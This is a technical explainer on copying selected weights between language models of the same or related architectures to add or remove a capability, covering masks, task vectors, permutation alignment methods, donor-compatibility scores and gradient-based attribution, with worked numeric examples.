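# Transferring subsets of weights between models to add or remove a capability

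## What it means to copy weights from one model to another

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and its predictions depend on its weights, a list of numbers that can run to billions. Weight transfer means overwriting a small share of the weights in one model, the recipient, with the weights at the same positions in another model, the donor. The aim is to add or remove one ability, called the target capability, while leaving the others unchanged. The target capability could be arithmetic in Arabic or a habit of answering in rhyme. Anyone can download models that share a design but differ in what they do well, and copying weights between two of them takes far less computing than training either one.

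### Weights, neurons and layers

The basic part of a neural network is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds a number called the bias and passes the total through a simple curve. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives an example with inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5. The total is 0.87, which a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 turns into 0.70. The bias acts like a fourth weight whose input is always 1, so it counts as a weight when weights are copied. Training adjusts the weights and bias in small steps, each meant to reduce the error in the network's predictions.

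Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. Their weights make up a table, the weight matrix, with one row per neuron and one column per input. Multiplying one row by the inputs yields one output number. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this an output channel. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, "layer" has the wider meaning of a block of several matrices. Some of these matrices carry out attention, which moves information between words through several parallel heads. The others form a feed-forward network, which contains the textbook kind of neurons.

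A model's architecture fixes how many layers, attention heads and matrix rows it has. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on Meta's Llama 3, the 8-billion-weight version has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads. It passes 4,096 numbers from layer to layer and widens them to 14,336 inside the feed-forward network. A matrix that widens them therefore has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, about 58.7 million. Every model with this architecture has a matrix of the same shape in the same place, so each entry, such as row 200, column 31 of that matrix in layer 17, has a counterpart in all the others.

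A program can then pair two models' weights by matching the entries in their stored lists. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a program that goes down one model's list and, at each entry, keeps the value, replaces it with the other model's value, or averages the two. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, changes the values but normally leaves the list of entries the same. If somebody adds a new part, such as an output layer for sorting texts into categories, its weights have no counterpart in the original. It is harder to tell whether two paired weights also do the same job, which depends largely on whether both models were derived from the same earlier model.

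### The replacement formula

Write r for the recipient's weights, d for the donor's and m for the transfer mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per weight. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CNT*, a method whose initials stand for Cross-Model Neuron Transfer, build the edited model like this:

new weights = (1 − m) × r + m × d

The multiplication is done position by position, so the recipient keeps its weight where the mask is 0 and gets the donor's weight where the mask is 1. The textbook neuron has three weights and a bias, so it can serve as a recipient with four weights. The donor values and the mask below are invented.

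| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient r | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Donor d | 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mask m | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New weights | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weight difference d − r | −0.1 | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Masked difference m × (d − r) | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the last row to the first gives the new weights again. Multiplying out the formula shows why:

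(1 − m) × r + m × d = r + m × (d − r)

Copying weights is equivalent to adding the weight difference, donor minus recipient, at the chosen positions only. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) express copying this way for a model and its fine-tuned version in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They interpret the mask, which marks the chosen positions, as the location of a skill, and the masked difference as a compact record of it. Unlike plain copying, adding the difference can also move a weight only part of the way towards the donor, for example halfway if the difference is multiplied by 0.5.

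Weight transfer resembles three better-known operations. Fine-tuning finds new values by training on examples, whereas weight transfer reuses values found by earlier training. Pruning sets the chosen weights to zero, whereas transfer replaces them with a working model's values. Whole-model averaging blends two models at every position, including those unrelated to the target capability, and Jin and colleagues note that doing this naively often degrades performance severely. In practice, people combine these methods. Jin and colleagues, for example, copy channels and then fine-tune briefly on 1,500 examples per ability.

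### Where the idea came from

The closest earlier method is the task vector. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) computes it by subtracting a model's original weights, position by position, from its weights after fine-tuning on a task. The task vector therefore contains every change that fine-tuning made. Adding it in full to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned model. Adding it to another model of the same architecture can transfer the skill, and subtracting it makes a model worse at the task. A year later, Panigrahi and colleagues asked how few of those changes matter. They introduced the masked formula, which they called model grafting, and found that about 0.01% of the weights could recover more than 95% of the fine-tuned performance.

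Panigrahi and colleagues made their donor models by fine-tuning each on a single task. Ilharco and colleagues had already tested task vectors from 427 compatible models on the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository, but used each vector whole. In 2026 several groups copied selected parts between models that other people had trained and released. Jin and colleagues moved channels between the mathematics and general-instruction versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family. *Beyond Learning* (2026) describes copying entire matrices of identical shape with no training afterwards. Zhao and colleagues copied individual weights.

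The subtraction means something different for released models. Suppose donor and recipient both come from one base model b, so that d = b + (donor's training) and r = b + (recipient's training). The base cancels, and the weight difference d − r is the donor's training minus the recipient's. Copying a weight brings in what the donor learned at that position and erases what the recipient learned there. Adding a task vector, the donor minus the base, leaves the recipient's training in place. *Enemray* (2026) reports a project that trained a base model further on Hassaniya, an Arabic dialect, subtracted the base, and added 70% of the difference to the instruction-tuned version of the same base. The sum still included the instruction tuning. Jin and colleagues also use "task vector" for donor minus recipient, which blurs the distinction between adding the donor's training and replacing the recipient's.

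### Adding, deleting, and what counts as success

The formula can add or remove a capability, depending on the donor. To add a capability, the donor must have it and the recipient must lack it or be poor at it. To remove one, the recipient has the capability and the donor lacks it, so the copied weights replace the ones that produced the behaviour. For example, if a company has fine-tuned a chatbot to answer in rhyme and wants to undo that, the version from before the fine-tuning is an obvious donor.

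Deletion is a form of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. Ilharco and colleagues give legal and ethical reasons for doing this, such as stopping an image classifier from recognising faces. They also insist on testing the model on control tasks, which fall outside the target, because it is easy to make a model worse at one thing if damage to its other abilities is ignored.

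Zhao and colleagues turn that worry into two inequalities:

- target condition: difference(edited model, donor) on the target capability ≤ ε
- preservation condition: difference(edited model, recipient) on everything else ≤ δ

Here "difference" is some measure of how far apart two models' behaviour is, and the experimenter chooses the tolerances ε and δ. Each condition is trivial to meet alone, but finding a mask that meets both is hard. A mask of all ones turns the recipient into the donor, which meets the target condition perfectly but may ruin the recipient's other behaviour. A mask of all zeros leaves the recipient unchanged, so it perfectly meets the preservation condition.

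This happens to be easy in the four-weight example. On the textbook's inputs, the recipient outputs 0.70, the donor 0.50, and the edited neuron 0.49, so the edit nearly reproduces the donor's output. When the second input is 0, the copied weight has no effect because it multiplies that input, and the edited neuron returns exactly the recipient's old value of 0.67. If the target capability were whatever uses the second input, copying one weight would have transferred it without changing the neuron's other behavior. In a language model, a single weight takes part in processing nearly every text, so nobody can count on an edit affecting only the target capability.

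Panigrahi and colleagues instead want the grafted model to match the fine-tuned one on the task, and the mask to contain very few ones. Copying few weights makes damage elsewhere less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a handful of influential weights can do a lot of harm. The preservation condition therefore needs its own test. This test matters even more for deletion, because a model that produces gibberish has also lost the ability to rhyme.

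### What can be copied, and how much

Nothing in the formula requires choosing weights one at a time. The ones in a mask can come in blocks, and researchers have used blocks of very different sizes. For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the dimensions above imply roughly these:

| Unit | What goes across | Weights per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | One entry of a matrix | 1 |
| Output channel | One row of a matrix | 4,096 in most matrices |
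| Feed-forward neuron | Its incoming and outgoing weights | 12,288 |
| Attention head | Its own slices of the query and output matrices | 1.05 million |
| Whole matrix | Every entry | 4.2 to 58.7 million |
| Layer | All matrices in the block | 218 million |

The transfer rate is the number of copied weights divided by the total number of weights in the model. In one of their additions, Zhao and colleagues report a rate of 0.00023, or 0.023%, which is about 1.8 million weights in a model with 8 billion. Two attention heads contain more weights than that, but Zhao and colleagues pick theirs from all layers. Despite the word "neuron" in the method's name, their mask acts on individual weights and can select one entry in a row without selecting its neighbours.

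With larger blocks, such as attention heads, it can be unclear which weights belong to the unit. In Llama 3, groups of four heads share one set of key and value weights, so copying those weights for one head also affects the other three. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports experiments on models in which each head has its own key and value weights. The researchers copied one mature head's query, key, value and output matrices, with the biases specific to that head, into an earlier checkpoint (a saved state from partway through training) of the same model. They left out the output bias because all heads in the layer share it. At three model sizes, copying that one head closed between 35% and 68% of the performance gap between the early and the mature model.

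The same kind of transplant can also have almost no effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) copied attention weights from a base model into its fine-tuned descendant, either for six heads or for a whole attention layer. A cue in the prompt swayed the model at a rate of 0.80 before the copy and 0.81 to 0.82 after it. The likely reason is that post-training had only tuned a mechanism the base model already had, so there was little for the copy to change. Even a component that matters a great deal to a behaviour can be useless for transfer if the donor and recipient have nearly the same version of it.

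### Measuring the change

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the usual test for the preservation condition. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One question, for example, is how many numbers there are in the list from 25 to 100. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The test set has 14,079 questions, so one percentage point is about 141 questions.

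Leading models now routinely score above 90% on MMLU, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), and the benchmark no longer separates them. This matters less here, because the comparison is between the same model before and after an edit, and most of the models are small enough for a drop in score to show. Memorised answers are a bigger problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs that 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, meaning that test material was already on the web, and an average drop of 7.0 points when the researchers changed the surface wording. If an edit hurt reasoning but spared memorised answers, the MMLU score could understate the damage.

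Two finer measures work on the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next word. Let P be the probabilities from a reference model and Q those from the edited one. Cross-entropy is the average of −log Q(word), with each word weighted by its probability under P:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(word) × log Q(word)

It is lowest when Q equals P, but even then it is not zero, because P itself is usually uncertain. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, subtracts that unavoidable part:

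KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(word) × log [P(word) / Q(word)] = H(P, Q) − H(P, P)

Suppose only two words are possible. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the edited model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 0.592, of which 0.500 is the reference model's uncertainty and 0.092 is the KL divergence. Swapping the roles of the two models changes the KL divergence to 0.105, so it matters which one serves as the reference. While the reference stays fixed, cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by a constant, so an edit that lowers one lowers the other by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues use cross-entropy to score weights and KL divergence to compare possible donors.

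Both measures detect shifts that MMLU misses, since a model can assign much less probability to the correct answer and still pick the right letter. However, a large divergence shows only that the edited model behaves differently from the reference, possibly better.

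## Which models can exchange weights

Any two models with the same architecture can exchange weights, but the exchange is useful only if weights in the same position have roughly the same function in both. When the models are trained from different random starting values, those functions end up in different positions, so a copied weight replaces one that had a different function.

### Same function, different order

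In a simple example, models A and B each have two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit applies relu, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In model A, the first unit takes x1 as input and the second takes x2, and the output is 2 times the first unit's value plus 3 times the second's. Model B has the same two units in the opposite order.

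| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2·relu(x1) | 3·relu(x2) | 2·relu(x1) + 3·relu(x2) |
| Model B | 3·relu(x2) | 2·relu(x1) | 2·relu(x1) + 3·relu(x2) |
| A with B's unit 1 | 3·relu(x2) | 3·relu(x2) | 6·relu(x2) |

A and B give the same output for every input, but copying B's first unit into A, with its incoming and outgoing weights, produces a model that counts x2 twice and ignores x1. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, A and B return 2 and the edited model returns 0. Averaging the two models' weights also fails, because both hidden units then receive the mean of x1 and x2 and the output becomes 5·relu((x1 + x2)/2). When x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the averaged model returns 0, while A and B return 2.

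The name for this freedom is permutation symmetry. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, give the general rule. Let P be a permutation matrix, a table of ones and zeros that reorders the rows of whatever it multiplies. If W₁ and b₁ are the weights and biases of one layer and W₂ the weights of the next, this change leaves the network's output as it was:

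W₁′ = P W₁,  b₁′ = P b₁,  W₂′ = W₂ Pᵀ

The n hidden units in a layer can be arranged in n! orders. For the 14,336 hidden units in one feed-forward network of Llama 3 8B, n! has more than 53,000 digits. Nothing pushes two separate training runs towards the same order.

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, shuffled the 8,960 hidden units in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and got the same outputs up to rounding error. The shuffle cut the cosine similarity between that layer and its counterpart in the instruction-tuned version from 1.000 to 0.002. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Shuffling whole attention heads in this model and two others left a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.15 between the attention weights.

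### Why relatives usually match

Fine-tuning starts from the ancestor's weights and changes them in small steps. These steps don't normally swap the functions of two units, so unit 200 of the fine-tuned model still does roughly what it did in the ancestor. Two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor therefore usually have their units in the same order.

Wang compared eight base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions. Training had changed almost every part of the models, including all 291 stored arrays in Llama-3.1-8B. Even so, the cosine similarity between matching layers was always at least 0.99. The change ranged from 0.6% of the size of the weights for Mistral-7B to 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B.

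Starting from the same base model stops helping two models exchange weights if one of them has since trained for long enough. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math both started from the Qwen2.5 base, then trained on large amounts of code and mathematics, respectively. Their similarity to the base is only 0.53 to 0.75. This is still far above the 0.002 of a shuffled layer, so most units probably kept their positions while their weights changed a lot.

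Wang also checked whether the drift matters by gradually blending a descendant's layers into those of its base and measuring the cross-entropy on Wikipedia text. For four instruction-tuned models, the cross-entropy never rose noticeably during the blending. For the 1.5-billion-weight Coder and Math models, it rose by 6.7 to 7.8, so the typical probability of the correct next word fell by a factor of roughly 800 to 2,400. Jin and colleagues moved channels between the mathematics and general-instruction versions of Qwen2.5, which belong to different groups in this comparison. The difference does not rule out a transfer, but it suggests that some fine-tuning afterwards is more likely to be needed.

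High similarity between two models' weights doesn't guarantee that they can exchange layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, every layer has a similarity of about 0.99 to its counterpart in the base model, but moving just the last layer towards the base raised the cross-entropy by as much as 2.76. When Wang copied 12 of the 26 layers of the Gemma-2-2B base into its instruction-tuned version, the MMLU score fell from 56.9 to 51.7. Somebody choosing a donor model therefore needs to test how copying its weights changes the recipient's behaviour.

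### The neural transfer rejection rate

CNT has such a test. Zhao and colleagues consider only donors with the recipient's architecture, and rank them by a score whose name comes from organ transplants, the neural transfer rejection rate. Computing it takes three steps:

1. Choose 10% of the weight positions at random and copy the donor's weights there into the recipient.
2. Run the original recipient and the edited model on the same texts, and average the KL divergence between their next-word probabilities, with the recipient as the reference.
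3. Do this M times with fresh random positions, and average the M results.

As a formula, with a bar for the average over texts:

rejection rate = (1/M) × Σ K̄L̄(P_recipient ‖ P_edited)

The score can be computed on any set of texts, and a lower score means a better match. Zhao and colleagues copy only 10% because copying more can badly damage the recipient model.

The average is 0.013 between Llama-3-8B and models that others fine-tuned from it. It is three times as high, 0.039, between those fine-tuned models and Llama-3.1-8B, a later release with the same architecture. Both are well below the 0.092 of the earlier two-word example, so even the worse match changes the output only mildly at this dose. The score is therefore better for ranking donors than for identifying unusable ones.

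It is unclear whether the ranking predicts damage. Yi-1.5-6B and its donor had the highest reported score, 0.043, against an average of 0.013 for the other models in the same experiment. After its edit, Yi-1.5-6B lost 6.21 points on MMLU, while the other four models changed by less than one point each. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to the poor match. But in their own comparison, a rival editing method that uses no donor lowered Yi-1.5-6B's score by 5.64 points and the other four models' scores by less than one point each, so Yi-1.5-6B may simply be more easily damaged by editing.

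A comparison with a fixed recipient is more convincing. Two candidate donors for one Llama model scored 0.0065 and 0.0254, and the edit from the closer donor left MMLU more than 2 points higher than the edit from the other. With only one recipient and two donors, this result supports the ranking but gives little evidence about how far to trust small differences in score.

Another option is to measure the distance between the two sets of weights, which doesn't require any texts or running the models. Zhao and colleagues report a 77% rank correlation between such a distance, which they do not define exactly, and the rejection rate. At 100%, both would put all pairs in the same order. Some agreement is expected, because copying a random tenth of the weights moves the recipient, on average, a tenth of the way to the donor, plus noise. They may not agree fully because some weights affect the output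 much more than others.

The score's main limitation is that it tests random weights, whereas CNT's final edit copies the positions that should change the target capability most. One of its additions copied 0.023% of the weights, less than a four-hundredth of the share copied in the compatibility test. Random changes partly cancel out, but selected changes push the same way, so a recipient can tolerate a large random copy and still be damaged by a small selected one. A low score also doesn't show whether the donor has the capability. An exact copy of the recipient would score 0 but be useless as a donor. The rejection rate can help rule out bad candidates, but only a trial of the actual edit can show that a candidate is good.

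### Matching units between unrelated models

When no close relative has the capability, the donor has to come from another line of training. Researchers have mostly studied this by trying to move a task vector. They start with a donor's base and fine-tuned versions, and try to give a separately pre-trained recipient what the donor gained from fine-tuning. Cruder methods include truncating a larger model's matrices to fit a smaller model and transplanting whole modules between model generations. Most tests use CLIP, a model that matches images with text and processes the images with a vision transformer (ViT). The tasks are image classification problems, such as recognizing traffic signs, textures and house numbers.

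To handle permutation symmetry, Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth and colleagues, 2023) looks for the order of one model's units that makes its weights most similar to the other's. As Rinaldi and colleagues describe it, the method measures similarity by multiplying paired weights and adding the products. In the example above, keeping A's units in order gives 0 for the incoming weights and 2×3 + 3×2 = 12 for the outgoing ones, a total of 12. Swapping the units gives 2 for the incoming weights and 2×2 + 3×3 = 13 for the outgoing ones, a total of 15. The method therefore swaps them, and copying then works. In a deep network, each reordering affects the next layer, and finding the best combination is computationally intractable. The method therefore solves one layer at a time with the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes.

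Git Re-Basin worked on simpler networks, but transformers cause two difficulties. If the program treats all attention heads as one layer, it can mix rows from different heads, which changes what the model computes. Each block also adds its output to its input, so the two must be in the same order. TransFusion, the extension by Rinaldi and colleagues, first pairs whole heads by comparing their singular values, which do not change when rows and columns are reordered. It then reorders units only within paired heads, and adds a matching reordering where a block's input and output are added. The reordered model provably computes the same function as before. TransFusion applies this reordering to the task vector and adds the result to the recipient, without data or training.

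Reordering prevents most of the harm from adding a task vector, but most of the skill still doesn't transfer. On house numbers, adding the raw task vector lowered a ViT-B/16 recipient's accuracy by 22.0 points. Git Re-Basin's reordering instead raised it by 0.8 points and TransFusion's by 3.6, while accuracy on a set of unrelated images fell by only half a point.

### Rotations, gradient signs and activations

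One possible reason is that units in separately trained models have no one-to-one counterparts. One model may represent in a single unit what another spreads over many. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in two ViTs with different pre-training. Images that were close together in one model's representation were also close together in the other's, but a unit-by-unit comparison showed almost no similarity. A rotation can translate between the models when a unit in one corresponds to a mixture of units in the other. Reordering is the special case in which each unit maps onto exactly one unit in the other model.

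In *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025) learn the rotation. For each layer, they replace the weight change ΔW with Uᵀ ΔW U, where U is an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or mirrors without stretching. U starts as the identity, which leaves ΔW unchanged. Training then adjusts U to reduce the recipient's errors on 100 labelled images per task, with a penalty that keeps U close to orthogonal. The task vector covers only attention weights because those transferred better than the full set.

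*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) describes GradFix, which leaves every weight in its original position and discards the changes that look harmful. It runs a few labelled examples through the recipient and computes the gradient, which shows whether increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. For each weight, GradFix finds the direction that lowers the error for the majority of examples, and keeps the task vector's entry only if its sign matches. If the task vector is (+0.3, −0.2, +0.1) and the majority directions are (up, up, down), GradFix keeps only the first entry and adds (+0.3, 0, 0), multiplied by a strength α, to the recipient's weights. Each remaining entry moves its weight in a direction that lowers the error, so for a small enough α the edit cannot raise the error on the data used to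 compute the gradient.

It is less clear how much of GradFix's gain comes from the donor. In one variant, Rinaldi and colleagues took the sign of every change from the recipient's gradients and only its size from the task vector. With one example per class, this variant averaged 64.2% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for the normal version and 54.4% for the untouched recipient. The donor seems to supply mainly a sensible step size for each weight. This still helps, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached about 60%.

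Bilinear coordinate alignment, or BiCo, the method of Son and colleagues, starts from how a task vector comes about. In a simple layer, each training step changes the weights by the product of two things: the input activations x, meaning the numbers that enter the layer, and the gradient g at its output. With learning rate η, the whole task vector is the sum over the steps:

τ = −Σ η gᵀ x

Translating τ into another model therefore takes one rotation for the inputs and another for the output gradients. BiCo runs a small labelled set once through both base models, then uses a direct formula, with no training, to compute the rotations that best map the donor's activations and gradients onto the recipient's. The recipient then gets R_outᵀ τ R_in. With 100 examples per task, aligning both inputs and outputs gave 79.7% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for outputs alone, 61.2% for inputs alone, and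 62.2% for the untouched recipient. The rotation matrices need not be square, so the two models can have different widths. If their depths differ, BiCo pairs layers by relative position.

ARIADNE moves no weights at all. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, record how fine-tuning changed the donor's activations after each block, and rotate that change into the recipient's coordinates. Then they solve for new weights in one matrix per block of the recipient, so that its activations shift by the same amount. The solution is a ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large changes. If H holds the inputs to that matrix and D the desired shift, the fit finds the ΔW that minimises

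‖H ΔW − D‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

plus a bias where the matrix has one. The inputs need no labels. Fitting D to the change in activations was important: when Rinaldi and colleagues made the recipient imitate the donor's final activations instead, average accuracy on a larger ViT fell from 84.4% to 76.2%.

### How much of the gain arrives

A fair measure divides the edited model's improvement over the untouched recipient by the improvement from fully fine-tuning that recipient. In one BiCo test, accuracy rose from 62.19% to 80.00%, while full fine-tuning reached 92.88%. BiCo therefore recovered 17.81 of 30.69 points, or 58%. The other shares are calculated the same way, except the one for orthogonal alignment.

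| Method | Data | Donor and recipient | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | None | ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/16 | 5% |
| Orthogonal alignment | 100 labelled images per task | ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/32 | 95% of few-shot fine-tuning |
| GradFix | 1 labelled example per class | ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/16 | 25% |
| GradFix | 50 labelled examples per class | T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5 (text) | 33% |
| BiCo | 5 labelled examples per class | ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/16 | 58% |
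| BiCo | 100 labelled examples per task | ViT-B/16 to a wider ViT | 54% |
| BiCo | 100 labelled examples per task | ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 (wider, deeper) | 47% |
| ARIADNE | 10 unlabelled batches | ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 | 52% |
| ARIADNE | 10 unlabelled batches | ViT-L/14 to ViT-B/16 | 46% |
| ARIADNE | 100 unlabelled batches | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights | 98% (instruction following) |
| ARIADNE | 100 unlabelled batches | Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 0.5 billion weights | 89% (instruction following) |

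The 95% for orthogonal alignment is not comparable with the other figures because it is measured against a recipient fine-tuned on the same few labeled images used to train the rotations. Kawamoto and colleagues raised average accuracy from 51.81% to 71.90%, while fine-tuning reached 72.88%. Since fine-tuning did slightly better, the reason to use orthogonal alignment is that it keeps the tasks in separate, reusable pieces. The labels on those images may account for as much of the gain as the donor does.

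A method's measured performance depends on who runs it. The 5% for TransFusion comes from Son and colleagues, who also measured 28% for GradFix with five examples per class, close to what its inventors found. BiCo itself gained less when another group tested it. Its inventors' accuracies on the eight tasks imply a gain of about 10 points between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. In the ARIADNE experiments, Rinaldi and colleagues got 3.2 points from BiCo on models of the same two sizes, with pre-training data of the same name. The calibration sets and other settings differ, and neither paper explains the gap. Except for TransFusion's, the shares in the table are best read as what each method can do when its inventors run it.

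There is less evidence for language models, and the results depend on the skill. Son and colleagues moved a task vector from the encoder of T5-3B, a text model, to that of the smaller T5-Large. They trained a simple classifier on top, and average accuracy rose by 12.3 points with 50 labelled examples but by only 5.0 with 200. ARIADNE transferred almost all of the gain in instruction following between two sizes of Qwen2.5, but mathematics scores hardly improved. The mathematics donor, a model with 1.5 billion weights, scored 76.3% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A recipient with 3 billion weights rose from 73.9% to 75.1%, and one with 0.5 billion rose from 33.2% to 34.2%. The larger recipient had little to gain because it already scored close to the donor. Rinaldi and colleagues suspect that the smaller one lacks the capacity to improve more.

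Orthogonal alignment, GradFix and BiCo need labelled examples of the task, while TransFusion needs no data. ARIADNE needs no labelled data for its fit, although the strength of its update was chosen on separate validation data. TransFusion, orthogonal alignment and BiCo transfer the whole task vector, and ARIADNE creates a new update for the recipient. Only GradFix keeps a subset of the task vector's entries, chosen by whether they suit the recipient. This selection does not identify the weights that hold the capability.

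Combining these methods with a small transfer mask is difficult. A reordering moves each chosen weight to one new position, so a mask that selects 0.02% of the donor's weights still selects 0.02% after TransFusion's alignment. A rotation generally spreads each weight over an entire matrix of the recipient, so the selection is no longer small. Copying a few individual weights is therefore still limited to closely related models, or at best to models whose units can be matched one to one.

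## Scoring individual weights for a capability

After choosing a donor, researchers have to decide which of its weights to copy. They could copy one weight at a time, test the model and restore the old weight, but a model with 8 billion weights would need 8 billion tests. Researchers therefore score all the weights at once. Each weight's attribution score estimates how much copying it would change the target capability. All but the simplest scores require the gradient of a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the desired behaviour. A single backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every weight.

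A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to compare the scores. Let its loss be (1 − ab)². The recipient has a = 0 and b = 0, so its loss is 1. The donor has a = 1 and b = 1, so its loss is 0. The product ab models a common situation in neural networks, where a signal passes through a weight in one layer and then a weight in the next, and is blocked if either weight is zero.

### Size of the weight difference

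The crudest score is the size of the difference, |d − r|. Computing it doesn't require prompts or running either model. *TinyR1-32B-Preview* (2025) describes merging models from different domains with Arcee Fusion, a tool that compares paired weights and favours the new model's value where the two differ most. The tool also accounts for how far the surrounding table of weights has shifted overall.

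In the example, both weights score 1. A third weight c that is 0 in the recipient and 5 in the donor would score 5 and rank first, even if it had no effect on the loss. The ranking is also the same for every capability, because the score doesn't depend on the capability.

The scores also depend on how the weights are scaled. In a network with relu units, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged. A donor with a = 2 and b = 0.5 has the same product, and so the same loss, as the donor with a = 1 and b = 1, but its scores are 2 and 0.5.

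### Gradients at the recipient

The gradient at the recipient measures how steeply the loss changes with each weight, so a large gradient marks a weight to which the target capability is sensitive. Zhao and colleagues compare their own score with gradient size in a test on removing bias. But the gradient alone contains no information about the donor, whose value for that weight may be almost the same as the recipient's or may lie in the direction that increases the loss.

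Multiplying the gradient by the weight difference solves both problems:

first-order score = −(d − r) × gradient at r

The minus sign makes the score positive when copying the weight should lower the loss. A weight with gradient −2 and difference 0.1 scores 0.2. A weight with gradient −0.5 and difference 1 scores higher, at 0.5, because copying changes it ten times as much, even though the loss is less sensitive to it. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's in both models no longer changes the scores, since the gradient halves wherever the difference doubles.

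If the donor's weight is zero, copying is the same as pruning, and the score reduces to the weight times its gradient. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, tested this measure by setting the weights with the most extreme products to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought scores on most of their tests close to zero. Choosing the same number of weights by size alone or by gradient alone did far less damage. The product therefore identifies influential weights that neither factor identifies alone, but these weights affect nearly everything the model does, and a transfer needs weights that matter for one capability.

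In *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that the sign of the product of a weight's change and its gradient matters much more than the sign of the change alone. They first multiplied the negative weight changes from post-training by one factor and the positive ones by another, and the model still solved 74% to 76% of the GSM8K word problems. When they instead assigned the same two factors according to the sign of the product, the model solved almost none of the problems in five of six settings and 27% in the sixth.

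All of this relies on the slope at one point, and in the two-weight example that slope is zero. The gradients are

∂L/∂a = −2b(1 − ab)  and  ∂L/∂b = −2a(1 − ab)

At the recipient, where a = b = 0, both are zero. The first-order score is then 0 for a, b and the irrelevant c, so it can't be used to tell which weights matter. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) discusses the same failure for scores on a network's internal signals. Where the loss is flat, a component scores close to zero even if changing it would change the output.

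Curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes, can sometimes help. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) starts from half the curvature times the squared weight difference, and replaces the curvature with an estimate that takes less compute. At the recipient in the example, the curvature for a is 2b², which is again 0. At the donor it is 2, so each weight scores 1, which is exactly how much the loss rises if one of the donor's weights is set back to 0. But the two scores add up to 2, while the difference in loss between the models is only 1.

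### Adding up gradients along a line

The most elaborate score collects gradients all the way from the recipient to the donor. Picture a series of blended models on the straight line between them, with t running from 0 at the recipient to 1 at the donor:

θ(t) = r + t(d − r)

Along this line the loss depends on the single number t. By the chain rule, its slope is the sum, over all weights i, of each weight's speed times its gradient:

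dL/dt = Σ (dᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂L/∂θᵢ

The fundamental theorem of calculus states that the total change in a function equals the integral of its slope. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

L(d) − L(r) = Σ (dᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂θᵢ dt

Each term on the right belongs to one weight. With the sign reversed, so that a fall in the loss counts as positive, the term becomes that weight's score:

Aᵢ = −(dᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂θᵢ dt,  and so  Σ Aᵢ = L(r) − L(d)

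The scores add up to the difference in loss between the two models. On the line in the example, a = b = t, and the gradient for either weight is −2t(1 − t²). Its integral from 0 to 1 is −0.5, so a and b each score 0.5, which adds up to the drop in loss from 1 to 0. The weight c scores 0 because its gradient is 0 everywhere on the line.

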